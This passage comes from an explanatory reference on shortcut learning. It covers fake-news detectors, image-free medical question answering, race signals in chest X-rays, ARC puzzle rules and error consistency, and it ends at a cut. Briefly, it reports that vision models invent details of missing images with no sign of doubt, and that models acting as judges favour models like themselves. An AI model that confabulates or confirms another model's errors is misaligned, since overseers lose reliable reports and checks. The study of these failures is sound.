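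The publishers' style remained. Reuters articles were full of "said" and the names of weekdays, while the fake ones contained phrases such as "featured image". This cue was spread across so many words that deleting a short list of them could not remove it.

To see what would happen when style became less useful, Verma trained two models on articles about politics and general news, then tested them on other subjects, such as world news. One was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word and pair of words. The other was DistilBERT, a small transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. Verma measured average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every fake article above every real one.

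| | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, same subjects | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Average precision, new subjects | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |
| Loss, in points | 5.2 | 12.9 |
| AUC, same subjects | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| AUC, new subjects | 0.9872 | 0.9654 |

DistilBERT beat the linear model on familiar subjects but lost 2.5 times as much average precision on new ones, where it did worse than the linear model in all five training runs. Verma concludes that DistilBERT used its extra capacity to fit publisher style more closely, and so lost more precision when the subjects changed.

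Average precision tends to fall when fake articles become rarer, though Verma wrongly treats it as unaffected by the mix of real and fake articles. Here the share of fakes dropped from 46% to 12%, so part of both losses must come from that change. But the two models were tested on the same articles, and AUC, which does not depend on the mix, also fell almost three times as far for DistilBERT as for the other model.

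The usual check did not reveal the problem. Developers normally hold back some of the training articles to test a model before using it, and DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on those. On the new subjects, it classified nearly every article as fake and scored 0.26. A better cutoff would have raised this to 0.80, but finding it would have required labelled articles on the new subjects. Testing on later articles instead of new subjects would not have revealed the problem either, because the publishers' styles barely changed over time.

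Verma also tested the detectors on LIAR, a collection of short political statements. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was more accurate than always answering "real". The statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles about 415, so the change in length may have contributed to the low scores. DistilBERT is very small by current standards, so the comparison does not show that larger models always rely more on shortcuts.

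### Two rules that the data cannot separate

A better training method would not necessarily have helped. Suppose a training set has 1,000 articles, and every true one comes from one agency and every false one from somewhere else. A rule that checks the facts and a rule that recognizes the agency's style would both give the correct answer for all 1,000 articles.

A training objective scores a rule *r* by comparing its answers with the labels, for instance by adding up a penalty ℓ(*r*(*x*), *y*) over all the articles. If two rules give the same answer for every article *x*, their totals are equal, whatever the penalty is. Collecting more articles of the same kind would not separate them. The direct translator and the human simulator in the vault problem also get equal scores when people label every training case correctly.

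Something other than the data then has to determine which rule the model learns. Developers can influence this by adding a preference for simple rules or choosing a different type of network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across an image, could not have learned to tell stars from moons by position. But these choices help only if the developer correctly guesses what the right rule looks like. A preference for simplicity would probably make the fake-news detector worse, because recognizing a house style is much simpler than checking facts.

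Adding examples on which the two rules disagree can make one rule fit the training data better than the other. If the training set includes ten false articles from the agency, the style rule gets all ten wrong and the fact-checking rule gets them right. Training on counterfactual pairs applies the same idea, using pairs of examples that differ only in the feature that should change the answer.

### Medical image questions without the image

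Models can also answer many questions about medical images without seeing them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six image and video benchmarks with the pictures removed. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and tended to keep more on the medical tests.

That percentage overstates the effect because it does not subtract lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them, scoring 50%, would still keep 71% of its accuracy.

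In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the roughly 573,000 public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of what the X-rays supposedly showed.

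The comparison favored the model, since no radiologist has studied half a million of the benchmark's questions. But it shows how much a superhuman component ability can raise a score. The model could not see anything, but it was extremely good at finding patterns in the wording. An overseer who went by the score alone would rate it above a radiologist.

When asked about a missing image, the models that can normally see images usually described one anyway, with invented details and no sign of doubt. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on most types of question. Benchmark designers often use a prompt like this to find questions that models can answer without the image, so they may be missing some.

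Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left only about a quarter of the questions. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than guessing among five options. The filter had probably selected questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the filtered score is not a fair measure of how well the model interprets images either. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models involved.

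Other studies found the same pattern. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), most models did better on Polish medical exam questions without the image than without the question text, and they beat chance when given only the answer options. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for cues in six medical datasets. The cues they list are the wording of the options, the accompanying clinical text, writing or marks on the image, and visible medical devices.

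A model can legitimately use the clinical text, because a patient's history is real evidence and a doctor might make a good guess from it before looking at the scan. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as proof that the model can read scans.

### Being able to use a cue and actually using it

A partial-input test shows what a model can do with only part of the input, but not whether it works the same way when given the full input. For example, a student who could guess an answer from the options may still read the question.

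Srikanth and Rudinger tested this difference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took examples that a premise-free classifier had answered correctly and edited the context to change the right answer, but left the telltale words in the hypothesis unchanged, so they now pointed to the wrong answer. Models trained on full examples, many of which contained such cues, still used the context and often overrode the cue. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on the cue, depending on the task and the data.

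Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with X-rays in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They point out that removing an image mostly reveals a model's default answer. When they replaced the X-rays with random noise and asked whether a finding was present, three models that normally used the images said "no" whenever they gave an answer. The models' accuracy then depended on how many of the correct answers were "no".

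Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question and swapped in another patient's X-ray. Sometimes the new patient had the same finding and sometimes the opposite, which should change the answer. They tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything. Another model changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. Four systems used the image. They changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the finding was reversed, and only 18% to 26% when it was not.

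The half of these four systems' answers that stayed the same after the swap could have come from the wording of the question or from misreading the second X-ray. One of the systems, an image classifier that never received any question text, still kept about 40% of its correct answers after the finding was reversed, so wording can't explain all the unchanged answers. Misreading is quite possible, since the systems scored between 50% and 73% on a balanced set of 200 cases, on which two radiologists scored 82% and 86%. The swap can show that an answer depends on the image, but an unchanged answer doesn't establish that the system relied on the question.

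## Medical images: models that see what radiologists cannot

Even when a model's answer does depend on the X-ray, it may depend on something in the image that radiologists cannot see. Radiology is an unusually direct test of superhuman component abilities because researchers can compare models and radiologists both on diagnosis, where they perform about equally well, and on features that only the model can detect.

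### Reading race from an X-ray

Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained standard image classifiers to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. The models also worked on X-rays from other hospitals, and one trained on X-rays from Boston scored about 0.95 on X-rays from Stanford. Models could also distinguish Black from White patients on chest CT scans and, less accurately, on mammograms (AUC 0.81).

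Self-reported race is a social category, so the models must have been using something in the images that correlates with it. Gichoya and colleagues tested each obvious candidate by either trying to predict race from it alone or removing it from the images to see whether the models could still predict race.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
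| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Disease | Use only X-rays with no finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest pixels, where bone shows up | about 0.95 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | Predict race from all four, without the image | 0.65 at most |

None of these came close to explaining the result, but the tests don't fully rule them out. Clipping may have left some bone visible, and a model trained on data with an equal mix of diseases scored only 0.75. Balancing the data probably made the training set smaller, which could account for some of that drop, but disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest. Gichoya and colleagues also accept that many weak signs could together explain the result.

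They could not locate the signal in the image either. When they divided the X-rays into nine squares, most squares alone were almost as informative as the whole image. They then applied a high-pass filter, which keeps fine texture and removes broad shapes. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the filtered images were X-rays, yet models trained on them still predicted race well. Models did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Heavier damage lowered performance, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones. Like the publishers' style in Verma's fake-news data, the signal is too spread out to remove by deleting a few parts.

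### How the X-ray was taken

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, traced part of the signal to technical settings such as the view, which is the direction the beam travels through the chest. Technicians can send the beam from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often with a portable machine at the bedside of someone too ill to stand. If a hospital X-rays one racial group at the bedside more often than another, a model can use the view as a clue to race. Lotter also reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view.

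Pixel brightness also carries information about race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe earlier work that predicted race from the grayscale histogram alone. This histogram records how many pixels have each shade of gray, but not where they are. Exposure settings and image-processing software affect it, but so does the patient's body.

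Radiologists can easily recognize a bedside view, but they don't have a tally of how often each view goes with each group across hundreds of thousands of images, like the tally of telltale words in SNLI. Some of this superhuman perception is therefore ordinary perception combined with a superhuman ability to track frequencies. That can't explain all of it, because Gichoya and colleagues still found the signal when they trained models on images from a single type of equipment or a single location.

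Removing the signal from the images has proved difficult. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to diagnose disease using only frontal X-rays, then measured how well a new final layer could read race from its internal state. The AUC was 0.64 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.62 at another. These figures measure how much racial information a diagnostic model happens to retain, which is why they are far below Gichoya and colleagues'. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.59 at the second hospital, removing about a quarter of the above-chance signal with almost no loss in diagnostic accuracy. It made no difference at the first hospital, although Sutariya and Petersen call cropping effective. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.57 at the second hospital, but diagnostic AUC also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70.

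Another approach is augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye distortion. Models trained this way retained less demographic information, and the gaps in their error rates shrank by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. These are proportions of the original gaps, so a racial gap of 10 percentage points would still be about 9.5. Developers can use this method without knowing any patient's race, age or sex.

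### Predicting beer and beans from knees

A pattern that a model detects and radiologists cannot see may reveal nothing about the body. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) illustrated this by training models on an absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

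A model could predict bean avoidance from knee X-rays by recognizing the clinic where they were taken, and Hill and colleagues do not think that knees themselves contain information about diet. The X-rays came from several clinics with different equipment, and in Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, a model identified the clinic from the same collection of X-rays with over 95% accuracy. Eating habits also vary from place to place. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients at one clinic avoid refried beans, but only 200 of 1,000 at another. A model using only the clinic would predict bean avoidance with an AUC of 0.62, almost exactly what Hill and colleagues found.

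The researchers had little success removing such confounders. Hill told Dartmouth Health (*AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*) that when they stopped a model from learning one cue, it learned another it had not used before. Models could even identify the year an X-ray was taken.

Testing a model at a new hospital is the usual way to tell a real sign from a local confounder. A model that relies on recognizing one of two clinics should fail at a third. The race classifiers pass this test, which is good evidence that they do not depend on the quirks of a single site, but weaker evidence that they do not depend on habits that hospitals share. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that COVID-19 detectors owed most of their performance to shortcuts, and warned that the same shortcuts can be present in outside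 data. If hospitals in Boston and Stanford both take more bedside X-rays of the same racial group, a model that uses the bedside view to predict race will work in both places.

### The same X-rays, read by a model and by radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model called CheXzero with radiologists on both diagnosis and demographics. CheXzero had learned from X-rays and their accompanying reports, without disease labels. On 666 chest X-rays, its AUC was 0.94 for fluid around the lungs and 0.92 for both lung opacity and an enlarged central chest. These results matched or exceeded those of three board-certified radiologists.

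Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, then tried to identify the sex, age group and race of the patients in 480 other X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to read the same attributes from CheXzero's internal state. It scored 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for identifying Black patients.

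The comparison favored the model in one respect, because the classifier learned from labelled examples while the researchers deliberately gave the radiologists no practice. The result therefore shows only that radiologists do not normally read race from X-rays. They might learn to with practice, as Pfungst eventually learned to read the same head movements as Hans. CheXzero still beat chance for most groups, though with lower scores, when the researchers replaced the trained classifier with written prompts about a patient's race, sex or age.

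CheXzero's mistakes were also spread less evenly across patient groups than the radiologists'. Yang and colleagues measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a condition who were judged free of it. Underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race for CheXzero than for the radiologists on all three conditions. On a much larger Boston dataset, CheXzero wrongly classified women, Black patients and patients under 40 as healthy more often than other patients.

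The direct comparison with radiologists on race is less certain than it looks. About 5% of the X-rays in the full dataset show Black patients. If the same is true of the 666 test images, only about 36 show Black patients, and fewer still show Black patients with any given condition. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, far smaller than so few patients could justify, presumably because they counted repeated resamples of the same images as new evidence.

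### Whether a diagnosis depends on race

CheXzero identifies race better than radiologists do, and its diagnoses show larger gaps between demographic groups than theirs, but these findings do not establish that the first causes the second. Gichoya and colleagues suggested a similar link in 2022 when they wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability", although they also said that their experiments had not established any new disparities. Showing that a model uses race requires evidence that its diagnoses depend on that information, in addition to evidence that race can be read from its internal state.

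In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between demographic groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognize a healthy X-ray, 0.71 for race when it was to find fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when it was to find a collapsed lung.

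These correlations cannot show that the encoding caused the gaps, because training settings that make a model retain more information about age might separately make its errors more uneven. Changing the encoding is a better test. One method in the study trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's internal state, and penalizes the model when the prediction is right. This method and another, which concentrates training on the group the model performs worst on, both closed a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults in missed diagnoses of an enlarged heart, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. This supports the view that the models had been using age but does not prove it, because the second method does not directly remove the encoding.

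The improvements did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly correlated with fairness elsewhere. In a separate example, a model trained at Stanford treated the sexes almost equally there, but in Boston it wrongly cleared sick women at a rate 3.2 percentage points higher than sick men. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave fairer results at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. Haoran Zhang, a lead author, told MIT that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients.

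### Removing an attribute to see what the model loses

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested use more directly. They used about 230,000 X-rays, six pretrained models and 24 patient characteristics, including 20 medical conditions from the patients' records. The procedure had four steps:

1. They ran each X-ray through a model to obtain its embedding, *X*, the list of numbers with which the model represents the image.
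2. They fitted a linear formula that predicts each of those numbers from one characteristic, such as the patient's sex.
3. They subtracted the predictions from *X*. For sex, this removes the difference between the average woman's embedding and the average man's.
4. They trained a new diagnostic classifier on what remained and compared its AUC with that of a classifier trained on the original embedding.

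If diagnosis gets worse, the original classifier was relying on something correlated with the characteristic. The losses in the table are averages over ten diagnostic findings.

| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the embedding | Loss in diagnostic AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

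Heart failure was the hardest of the three characteristics to read but mattered at least ten times as much as the others, probably because it enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, which are among the findings the classifiers had to detect. Across all the characteristics, the strength of the statistical link between a characteristic and a finding explained about half the variation in the losses. Relying on signs of heart failure to find fluid in the lungs isn't necessarily a shortcut, and the procedure cannot distinguish a legitimate sign from a misleading one.

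Its main limit is that it removes only linear information. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for all men, +1 for half of women and −1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both sexes, so the subtraction changes nothing, and a linear reader cannot separate them using this number. A reader that ignores the minus sign can separate them perfectly. Real embeddings evidently contain such patterns. After the removal, a small neural network could still identify sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Both figures are higher than the linear reader's before the removal.

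The diagnostic classifiers in the study were linear, so they could not have used such patterns. Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear removal method on five characteristics and got the same ranking, with sex and race having about a fifth of the effect of heart failure. This makes it less likely that the linear method had hidden a large effect. But hospitals often use models whose internal layers developers have adjusted for a particular task, and the study does not show whether such a model would make more use of race.

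### Equal rankings, unequal errors

A model can treat patients unequally even when the loss in AUC is small. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital also needs a threshold, the score above which the model reports disease. Suppose a model adds five points to the score of every patient in one group. The ranking within the group stays the same, but more of its healthy patients cross the threshold and get false alarms, while the model misses fewer of its sick patients. If a model used race in this way, a measure based on AUC could largely fail to detect it.

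*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in tests of 117 chest X-ray classifiers on patients from two hospitals. No classifier showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. But with the same decision threshold for all patients, false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition.

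The result helps reconcile the large gaps in Yang and colleagues' 2024 study with the tiny losses in Kim and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues measured differences in error rates at a threshold, while Kim and colleagues measured losses in AUC. The result does not show why one group's scores are higher. The classifiers might use race, or the groups might differ in other illnesses or in how doctors labelled their X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern with an untrained image network with random weights, so the pattern cannot be due to a particular way of training the network.

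Gaps in performance between racial groups can also persist after a model's signal for race is removed. Kim and colleagues found that removing the linear signal for race reduced the gap in AUC between the best and worst groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing the signals for heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, which are correlated with race, widened it to 0.079. Part of this gap is probably noise, because some gap between the best and worst of four groups would appear in a finite sample even if the model performed equally well for all of them. The groups' average AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. Sutariya and Petersen also describe earlier work in which racial disparities in missed diagnoses tended to disappear after researchers allowed for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

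### What a clinician can check

A radiologist reviewing a model's diagnosis can look for the finding it reports. If the model reports a collapsed lung and both lungs are plainly inflated, the radiologist can overrule it. They can also notice a tube, a metal token or that the image was taken at the bedside, and consider whether it might have influenced the answer.

Radiologists cannot see a pattern that exists only across many patients. When a model raises 12 more false alarms per 100 healthy patients in one group than in another, a radiologist who reviewed 25 healthy patients from each group would expect only three more in the first group, which could easily be chance. A radiologist may also wrongly overrule a model that has detected a sign too faint to see, as in Manheim's cancer example.

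Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer, offer only partial help. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget et al., 2025) covered up different parts of medical images and found that models could rely on irrelevant areas. In photographs of the eye, however, a model could focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature. A radiologist who saw that region highlighted would be wrongly reassured. Models can identify a patient's race from almost any part of an X-ray, so there may be no suspicious area to highlight.

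Automated checks for shortcuts can also be wrong. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 methods for detecting shortcuts in embeddings. Three of them flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. On real chest X-rays, between two and four of the other ten flagged race, depending on the model and dataset. A hospital that used only one method could easily get a false alarm or miss a real shortcut.

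Counting errors separately for each group is simpler, and it works even if nobody knows which cue the model is using. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. But both checks require a record of each patient's group, and three of the five public X-ray collections in the comparison with radiologists don't record race.

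## Comparing how people and models reach the same answer

The X-ray studies could compare a model's diagnoses with a radiologist's, but the model's output did not show how it reached them. Puzzles allow a closer comparison because people and models can both write down the rule they used. Researchers have also checked whether people and models get the same questions wrong, and for a few simple tasks they have traced the computation inside the model.

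### The rules that solvers state

In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection of 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues gave these puzzles to three models from 2025 and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. They compared the results with answers and rules that people had given in an earlier study.

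The models received each grid as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each color. In this form, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60.2%. People solved 73%.

The researchers then classified each rule as "intended" if it used the concept the puzzle was meant to test, "unintended" if it fit the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the digits for their colors, and removed the first two shapes on its list. The grids in this table are invented to show how such a rule can seem to work, and all their shapes are the same size.

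| | Shapes from top to bottom | Intended rule removes | Gemini's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Blue (1), green (3), yellow (4), red (2) | Blue and red | Blue and red |
| Test | Yellow (4), blue (1), red (2), green (3) | Yellow and green | Blue and red |

The digits are arbitrary labels, and someone looking at colored shapes would have no reason to put blue before red. Gemini's answer to the real puzzle was wrong, as it is in the second row.

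An unintended rule can also lead to the right answer. In a run where o3 could write and execute Python code, it solved 75.6% of the puzzles, and about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. In the run that scored 77.1%, the figure was about 32%. For people it was about 7%, but the researchers could not classify the rules behind another 19% of people's correct answers because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, and excluding the unclassified answers puts the human figure at 9%, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

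The 27% includes some unintended rules that are quite reliable, so it is not a count of shortcuts. To find the lowest shape in an overlapping stack, Claude looked for the color that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the one below, but it would fail if the top shape were a hollow ring. In a puzzle about containment, Gemini checked whether the area next to a cell was connected to the edge of the grid, which is a sound way to tell outside from inside for any closed shape. Beger and colleagues class both rules as unintended but stress that unintended does not mean incorrect.

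When the models received pictures of the grids instead of digits, their scores fell sharply and the error was in the opposite direction. The table shows o3's results with Python.

| Input | Correct answers | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Images | 29.2% | 40.0% |

With images, o3 often found the right rule but then misjudged the size of the grid or put a shape in slightly the wrong place. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the image puzzles but solved only 5.8%. An overseer who looked only at scores would overestimate how well these models grasp the concepts in the text version and underestimate it in the image version.

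The people in the study saw pictures, so their results are not directly comparable with those of models that read digits. People who had to work from digits might notice the same coincidences, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing others' use of high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

The rules of newer models were not analyzed, but in a preliminary test, GPT-5.2's scores on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67% when each digit was replaced by a symbol such as "&" or "@". The symbols carry the same information about color, so the model depended on the usual notation, perhaps because it was using the order of the digits or just because it had been trained on grids written with digits.

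### Shared operations and inconsistent answers

A rule based on color codes may give the right answer on one test grid by luck, but it is unlikely to do so on ten. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. They generated 1,600 puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, and tested models with publicly available weights on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

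This rate of solving all ten grids is poor, but it understates the model's ability. If the model had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten in about 1% of puzzles. It did better than that, so it must have understood some rules well. Small slips also lower the score sharply. A model that knew every rule but had a 10% chance of a copying error in each grid would complete only 35% of the puzzles. The study compares models with one another rather than with people, so it does not show how often a person would get all ten right.

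Mondorf and colleagues also looked for signs of abstraction inside the models. They recorded a model's internal state just after it had read a puzzle's three demonstrations. They then measured how often the states for two puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recoloring or removing objects, were closer to each other than to the state for a puzzle requiring a different operation. Chance would be 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure peaked at 73% in the later layers and was still 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The states were grouped less clearly by ConceptARC's concepts (65%) and least clearly by which objects the rule applied to (58%).

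That last figure suggests how both studies can be right. In the puzzle about the top and bottom shapes, Gemini recognized that it had to remove two shapes but chose the wrong two. A model could have a general idea of removal and still rely on coincidences to decide what to remove.

As the researchers acknowledge, the clusters do not show that the models use these abstractions to find their answers. One reason for caution is VARC, a small network they trained only on the new puzzles. Its internal representations were grouped by operation even more strongly, at 86%, yet it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. When they retrained it with 24 demonstrations per puzzle instead of three, it completed 58%, more than any of the large models.

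### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

People and o3 also found different ConceptARC puzzles hard. People solved 89% of the puzzles about cleaning up a noisy picture, while o3 solved 47%. But o3 solved 80% of the counting puzzles, while people solved 61%. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposes measuring such differences question by question, with a number called error consistency.

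Suppose two solvers answer the same questions with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂. Let *A* be the share of questions on which they agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement would occur by chance even if their errors were unrelated:

*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

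κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

A value of 1 means that the two solvers fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict. The imaginary model from the start of this reference scores 75 out of 100 by reading a cue. If a person also scores 75, *E* is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.625. The model fails mostly on questions without the cue, while the person finds both kinds of question equally hard, so they would agree on about 62 or 63 questions and κ would be about 0. If they agreed on 85, κ would be 0.6.

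*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ in terms of copying. If two solvers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.2 is the value we would expect if one copied the other's result on a fifth of the questions and answered the rest independently.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331. The figure was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a network modeled on the brain. The two networks' mistakes were much more similar to each other, with a κ of 0.711.

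According to Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, two solvers with the same method must share errors, but sharing errors does not prove that they have the same method. For example, two sorting programs can use different procedures and always give the same output. Shared errors are not strictly necessary either, because two people with the same method would have a low κ if most of their errors were careless slips. The human figure of 0.331 is therefore a better standard for a model than a perfect 1.

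Klein and colleagues reanalyzed later data on 52 networks and confirmed that people resemble one another more than the networks resemble people. Most of the differences between individual networks were too small to trust. In a popular ranking of brain-like models, any of the top ten could have been in second place. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each solver, many more than most studies with people have used.

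Error consistency also becomes less useful as models overtake people. If a person scores 75% and a model 95%, their results match most closely when the person also missed every question the model missed. They would then agree on 80% of the questions, and κ would be only 0.27. If the model were perfect, κ would be 0 regardless of which questions the person missed. A low κ for a superhuman model may therefore reflect only its higher score.

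Harder tests can bring the scores closer together. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people and 58 vision models on photographs distorted in six highly artificial ways that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as rebuilding each image as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people, but κ between models and people was only about 0.15 to 0.45. A similar pattern appears in chart reading. Using six tests, *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that every model's errors resembled people's errors much less than people's errors resembled one another's.

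Models may also be growing more alike. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If an overseer uses a second model to check the first, the second may confirm an error because it is prone to the same mistake.

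### Conditions for a fair comparison

Sometimes people and models make different errors because the test treats them differently. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws a parallel with research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They appear to have the knowledge and to lack the muscle control to show it. Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with an experiment in which it changed the result:

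- **Give the machine human limits.** Researchers made adversarial images that had to fool networks looking through a simulated retina. The changes to the images then became visible, and people who glimpsed an altered cat tended to see a dog.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** A network that sees a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
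- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognize an object from a small piece of a picture, but below a certain size they suddenly fail. Networks had seemed to decline gradually, but the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen for networks, the networks also failed suddenly.

The second condition is the one missing from the ConceptARC study, where people never had to work from digits.

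Some differences survive these adjustments. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial. Nine image networks did little better than chance at it, although they could learn whether one shape was inside another. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) concluded that such tasks might not require feedback connections like the brain's, although some researchers had suggested they did. Some of this weakness remains. In the study by Mondorf and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right for puzzles about centers and 36% for those about "same" and "different", though these puzzles require much more than a single judgment.

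Fair comparisons matter most to scientists who want to know whether people and models think alike. Firestone argues that if a pattern is too fine for the human eye, people's failure to notice it is weak evidence of how their minds process images. But the model can still use a pattern that an overseer can't see.

### How a model adds two numbers

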